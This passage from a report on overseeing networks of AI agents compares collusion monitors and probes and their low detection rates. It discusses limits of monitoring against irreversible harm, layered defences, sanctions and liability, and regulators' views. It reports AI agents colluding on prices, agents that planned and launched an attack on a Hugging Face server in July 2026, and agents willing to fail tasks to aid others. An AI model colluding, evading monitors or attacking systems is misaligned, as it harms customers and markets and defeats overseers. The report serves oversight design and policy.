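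| Coalition advantage | The reward for every possible choice | None | Luck; useful private information | Some: simulated teams |
| Text monitor | Messages | Before the group decides | Honest agents that favour the same option | Weak: caught 10–25% of attempts before the vote |
| Activation probe | Activations | Often from the round in which the instruction arrives | Honest private coordination | Some: mostly detects instructions |
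| J-PACT | Activations from agents on one model | One to three rounds of observation | Honest pairs with a shared topic | Weak: close to guessing on new tasks |

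## What can monitoring not prevent, and who should control it?

An indicator is useful only if someone can still act on it. Once an agent has published a secret, emailed a customer's data or executed a trade, an alarm comes too late. Nagaraj and Lee argue that no monitor, however good, can lower the risk of such events.

### Harm that leaves no time to react

They divide the risk that a system leaves its safe range into three parts:

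chance of failure ≈ ordinary fluctuations + misbehaviour that reaches a limit before the monitor stops it + irreversible events

A monitor affects only the second part. The first depends on the system's design, such as how far below its borrowing limit a trading agent normally operates. Their impossibility result concerns the third.

Suppose that irreversible events happen at random at an average rate Λ. The number of events in a period T then follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of ΛT, so the chance of having none is e^(−ΛT), and

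probability of at least one irreversible event = 1 − e^(−ΛT)

The formula has no term for the monitor, so the probability of failure stays the same if the operator adds monitors, lowers the alarm threshold, changes how often the monitors check or gives them more power to intervene. At a rate of 1% a month, the probability is 45% over five years. It approaches 100% as the period grows, so failure is eventually certain unless someone changes the rate.

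According to Nagaraj and Lee, only prevention can do that, by taking the action out of the agent's reach. If the actions that an operator removes account for half the rate, the five-year probability falls from 45% to 26%. A trading firm can enforce an order limit at the gateway to the exchange to block oversized orders. A software company can give a coding agent read-only access so that it can't delete the live database. Nagaraj and Lee note that industries with long experience already put their hardest controls on irreversible actions.

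They give two further arguments for prevention. First, an agent can't misuse a permission it doesn't have, however capable it becomes, while detectors have to improve whenever agents do. Second, if an attacker has a fixed amount of effort, better detection of reversible harm will push that effort toward irreversible harm.

### The assumption behind the result

Nagaraj and Lee's conclusion follows almost directly from their assumption that the irreversible action takes no time and that nothing a monitor does while the system runs can change how often the action occurs. Their simulation illustrates the result but doesn't test the assumption, because the program sets the time of each catastrophe independently of the monitor.

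The assumption is reasonable for an instant action without warning signs. An agent might behave normally for months, giving a monitor nothing to detect, and then post customer records publicly because it misread one instruction.

The argument that harm can happen too fast for monitoring to stop it is much weaker when the harm takes planning. In July 2026, 72 hours passed between the first message on the agents' rebuilt board and their first command on a Hugging Face server, and the agents discussed their plans openly. Stopping them during those three days would have made the attack less likely, even if each step was instant.

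Suppose an agent is safe in normal conditions, but once it starts to misbehave it takes irreversible actions at a rate of 0.05 an hour. The chance of at least one such action is 39% if nobody intervenes for ten hours, but 5% if a monitor stops the agent after one hour. Nagaraj and Lee allow the rate to be higher during misbehaviour, but they still assume that the monitor can't end the misbehaviour. This is hard to reconcile with their own list of interventions, which includes revoking an agent's permissions, because an agent that has lost its permission to make payments can no longer make them.

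Some risk remains even with a fast monitor, because an agent may act before it gives any sign or before the monitor responds. The impossibility result holds for this remaining risk. Nobody has measured how large the remaining risk is for real agents, and it probably differs greatly between an agent that sends emails and one that needs days to plan an attack.

The paper acknowledges that the result also fails if an action takes time to become final. The monitor in its trading example needs about 3.6 seconds to detect a problem and react, so it can't stop a payment that is final immediately, but it could stop one that settles after an hour. The paper counts a settlement delay as prevention because the designer builds it in beforehand. But the delay only helps if someone checks the payment in the meantime and can cancel it, so prevention and monitoring depend on each other here.

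People could also approve irreversible actions before they take effect. In the earlier network with 10,000 messages a second, if one message in a million requested such an action, there would be 864 requests a day. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take 18 people. If one message in a thousand did, it would take 18,000. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that there is a clear risk of people no longer exercising judgement and approving whatever the AI suggests. Their study, from Queen Mary University of London, received funding from Microsoft.

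### Monitoring as one layer of four

Tomašev and colleagues are concerned that a designer can remove a dangerous action only after recognising the danger, and that a network of agents may do harm in ways nobody foresaw. They therefore propose four layers of defence and expect none to be sufficient alone.

| Layer | Examples | How monitoring can support it |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Controlled connections to the outside world; limited permissions for each role; fees for harmful activity; deposits | Shows when an agent breaks a rule or crosses a limit |
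| Safety of each agent | Resistance to attacks; a reliable way to stop the agent | Shows when a certified agent starts to behave differently |
| Monitoring and oversight | Risk indicators; trained human overseers; attack exercises; tools for reconstructing incidents | – |
| Regulation | Liability; safety standards; insurance; international agreements | Provides evidence of who did what, and data for setting premiums |

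The first layer contains much of what Nagaraj and Lee would call prevention. Agents would reach outside data through approved gateways instead of browsing the web, and people would check the agents' outputs before they affected the real world. The market would also have separate sections, so that an agent that runs code, for example, could call one that holds data only through a slow, monitored gateway.

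These restrictions have a drawback that Tomašev and colleagues call the "leakage problem". The market is valuable because its agents can affect the world, but every channel that lets them do so can also let harm spread beyond the market. An operator that banned every irreversible action would lose much of the benefit of having agents, so it has to choose which ones to ban. Records of near misses are probably the best guide. OpenAI had two warnings before July that agents were using a software-installation service to contact one another, and it could have closed that channel after either one.

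Monitoring may also lower the rate of harm by deterring it. Misconduct doesn't pay if

chance of being caught × penalty > gain from misconduct

If an owner gains $100 from letting its agents collude and has a 20% chance of being caught, the penalty has to exceed $500 to deter the owner. If better monitoring raises the chance to 50%, a penalty above $200 is enough. Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents put down a deposit before accepting high-stakes tasks and lose it if an independent AI overseer confirms malicious or negligent conduct. For an owner with no other assets, the deposit is the largest possible penalty, so its size should depend on how likely the monitor is to catch misconduct.

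Monitoring may also reduce the rate of irreversible events through deterrence, but deterrence works only on someone who foresees the penalty and wants to avoid it. It won't prevent an accident that the owner never imagined. Penalising individual agents might not have worked in July either, because some of them were willing to fail their own tasks to help the others.

### What can follow an alarm

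Since most alarms about rare misconduct will be false, an agent shouldn't automatically lose its deposit when an alarm is raised. Idowu and colleagues propose matching the response to the strength of the evidence. A weak signal would lead only to closer scrutiny. Stronger evidence would lead to an audit and perhaps to limits on communication, and penalties would follow only when confidence is high.

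**Audits.** An auditor can reconstruct the agents' past interactions, replay an episode under changed conditions, or check whether the agents still coordinate when they can't communicate. Idowu and colleagues would also audit some agents at random. If audits followed only alarms, agents could learn to behave well only when they expected an audit.

**Sanctions.** A platform can lower an agent's reward or reputation score, take away a capability such as shared memory or a private channel, keep the agent away from valuable deals, suspend it, or ban it permanently. In a simulation by Chica and colleagues, pricing agents on competing platforms lost reward whenever their prices were above the market average, and collusion fell almost to zero as the penalty grew. But the researchers controlled how the agents learned, which a marketplace doesn't do for other companies' agents. The rule would also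 punish a seller that charges more than average because its costs are higher.

**Leniency.** Competition authorities often give immunity to the first cartel member that confesses, so each member has to worry that another will confess first. In 2016 the European Commission fined members of a truck makers' cartel €2.93 billion, but MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel. A platform could similarly give immunity to the first agent that reports collusion, with smaller rewards for later or incomplete reports.

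Idowu and colleagues describe a version by Banerjee that requires no confession. The platform guarantees the revenue of the first seller to cut its price, but pays only if the others respond by cutting theirs. In Lee's simulated market, a seller that undercut the others and was then punished for two periods would earn a profit of 0.50 over the three periods, compared with 0.60 for keeping its price high. If the platform raised the seller's profit in the two punished periods to the usual 0.20, the seller would earn 0.74. Every seller would then want to be the first to cut. In Banerjee's analysis, prices return to the competitive level at once and the platform never has to pay. The rule would probably do less against Lee's Claude and Gemini agents, which kept their prices high even though they rarely punished undercutting.

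**Whistleblowers.** A platform can also pay agents a bounty for reporting others, if an overseer confirms the report, or use separate observer agents that don't compete in the market. Even a moderate chance of exposure can discourage collusion.

Confessions and reports from AI agents raise problems that those from humans mostly don't. An agent that learned to keep prices high by trial and error may have no internal representation of collusion, and so nothing to confess. Others may file false reports against competitors, or take turns colluding and reporting to collect rewards. An agent's account of its own reasoning is also hard to verify, whereas a human informant can hand over emails. Platforms should therefore require logs with every report and keep the bounty below what agents could gain by staging an offence.

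### Which agent, and which owner?

Suppose again that Agent C reports thousands as millions, and a customer loses money by trading on the finished analysis. The developer of C's model may have known that it sometimes confuses units. The company that turned the model into a document reader may have left out a check. Only the company that runs Agent A knew that a customer would trade on the result.

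Reed and colleagues find this pattern throughout the AI supply chain. Developers know their models' weaknesses but not how the models will be used, while users know the purpose but may never learn of the weaknesses. Fair accountability requires someone with both knowledge and control, and often nobody has both. Reed and colleagues consider treating agents like employees, whose conduct has always been the firm's responsibility, but note that agents are less predictable and can't reliably explain their decisions. They would keep primary responsibility with the regulated firm that uses the agent, and give developers and intermediaries a share based on what they contributed, knew and could have prevented. This is sensible, although working out the shares could take far longer than the incident.

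Tomašev and colleagues suggest company law as a precedent, because it can hold a firm liable without identifying the employee at fault. The comparison works best when all the agents have one owner. A group of agents from ten companies has no assets of its own, so the law would still have to divide liability among the companies.

Sanctions on an agent are easy to escape. Idowu and colleagues imagine a developer that responds to a ban on "Model A" by releasing "Model A.1" with 1% of its parameters changed. A ban or a bad reputation should therefore follow the legal owner. But if the collusion emerged without anyone programming it, a heavy fine on the owner may be unfair. If the marketplace has a reliable estimate of the competitive price, it could instead refund overcharged customers from the sellers' extra profits and decide later who is to blame.

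### Who should run the monitor?

The parties that see the most aren't always the ones with the best reasons to act on what they see.

| Who monitors | Main advantage | Main conflict or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Can read its model's activations and change the model | An alarm may delay its product or expose it to claims |
| Marketplace | Can enforce rules immediately | Loses fees when it halts trade, and may run its own agents |
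| Independent auditor | Has no stake in the agents' performance | May depend on the audited company for fees and access |
| Public authority | Can demand records and impose penalties | Often acts late, and its powers usually stop at the border |

Idowu and colleagues would separate oversight from operation even within a company, so that the team that improves the agents' performance can't set the thresholds for detecting collusion. They would also have outsiders review the system regularly, though the terms of a review can limit its independence. For example, OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate the July attack, but it chose the dates they could examine and could redact what they published.

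Tomašev and colleagues also mention "regulatory markets", in which licensed private auditors and insurers compete to check compliance with goals set by the public. Competition could make oversight cheaper and quicker, but companies might choose the most lenient auditor. An insurer has a better incentive because it pays when it misjudges a risk, up to the limit of the policy. A regulator could strengthen auditors' incentives by assigning them to companies.

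Leaving prevention entirely to companies is also likely to produce too little of it. Suppose removing a dangerous permission costs a company $5 million in lost business, and prevents expected harm of $2 million to the company and $10 million to others. The company will keep the permission, although society would gain $7 million if it didn't. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, this gap grows with the number of others a failure could reach. This is a strong argument for public rules on the most connected agents, whoever does the day-to-day monitoring.

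A public authority doesn't have to run all the monitoring itself, and a single central monitor would be dangerous. Its staff could see every company's trades, and whoever controlled it could halt a competitor's agents or leave a friend's unchecked. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or a group of very capable agents, might capture such infrastructure and disable it or use it as a weapon. Capture can also be gradual. Idowu and colleagues cite research on regulators who came to share the outlook of the industry they supervised after years of contact with it. Some agencies rotate their staff for this reason.

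Tomašev and colleagues want several independent bodies with the authority to investigate and intervene. Much then depends on how many of them must agree before a halt. As an example with invented numbers, suppose there are three bodies that fail independently, each with a 10% chance of missing a real emergency and a 1% chance of misusing its power in a given year.

| Rule for halting the network | Chance of missing an emergency | Chance of a wrongful halt in a year |
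|---|---|---|
| Any one body can order it | 0.1% | 3% |
| Two must agree | 2.8% | 0.03% |
| All three must agree | 27% | 0.0001% |

A reasonable compromise would be to let any one of the three bodies slow the network for a few minutes, but require two to stop it or extend the slowdown. Sharing control this way would help less if all three bought their monitoring software from the same company.

Power should be divided in a similar way to protect privacy. One body could watch the pooled times and amounts, and another could decide whether an alarm justified reading the underlying messages. The first body then could not read a company's messages simply by raising an alarm.

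### The Bank of England's position

The Bank of England has moved from watching for the problem to considering specific controls. Jonathan Hall, an external member of its Financial Policy Committee, suggested in a 2024 speech, *Monsters in the deep?*, that AI could harm financial stability. In October 2025 he told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets, according to Commons's *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. The Treasury Committee complained in January 2026 of a "wait-and-see" approach. The Bank rejected this in a letter published in April, saying that it was running scenario analyses and simulations, as Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports.

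Sarah Breeden, the deputy governor for financial stability, went further in June. In *Agents of change*, a speech to a European Central Bank forum, she said that the next technology surprise must not become a test of financial stability. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* reports her view that firms probably can't expect a person to oversee everything their agents do. The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, using simulations to study which features of agents lead to herding. They are also considering whether markets need circuit breakers or kill switches for faulty AI models. Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026) describes the speech as Breeden's first signal that rules specific to AI are needed. The blog post *Agents of Change, Indeed* reports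 that the Financial Stability Board had called for tighter safeguards on agents earlier that month.

By November, Hall was warning that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of buyers and sellers that markets depend on, according to Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026). Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Financial Policy Committee also examined what happens when many agents react to similar information or interact across institutions. These warnings are about what agents could do, so they don't contradict Hall's 2025 statement that he saw no systemic risk at the time.

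A kill switch could interrupt a wave of selling that builds over minutes, as the pause in 2010 seems to have done, but it can't reverse trades that agents have already made. A limit at the exchange's gateway is better protection against a single disastrous order. The switch would need an operator that other countries accept. Breeden warned that new AI capabilities can spread across borders through shared technology and global financial firms, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*. If only London halted trading, agents could keep selling in other markets.
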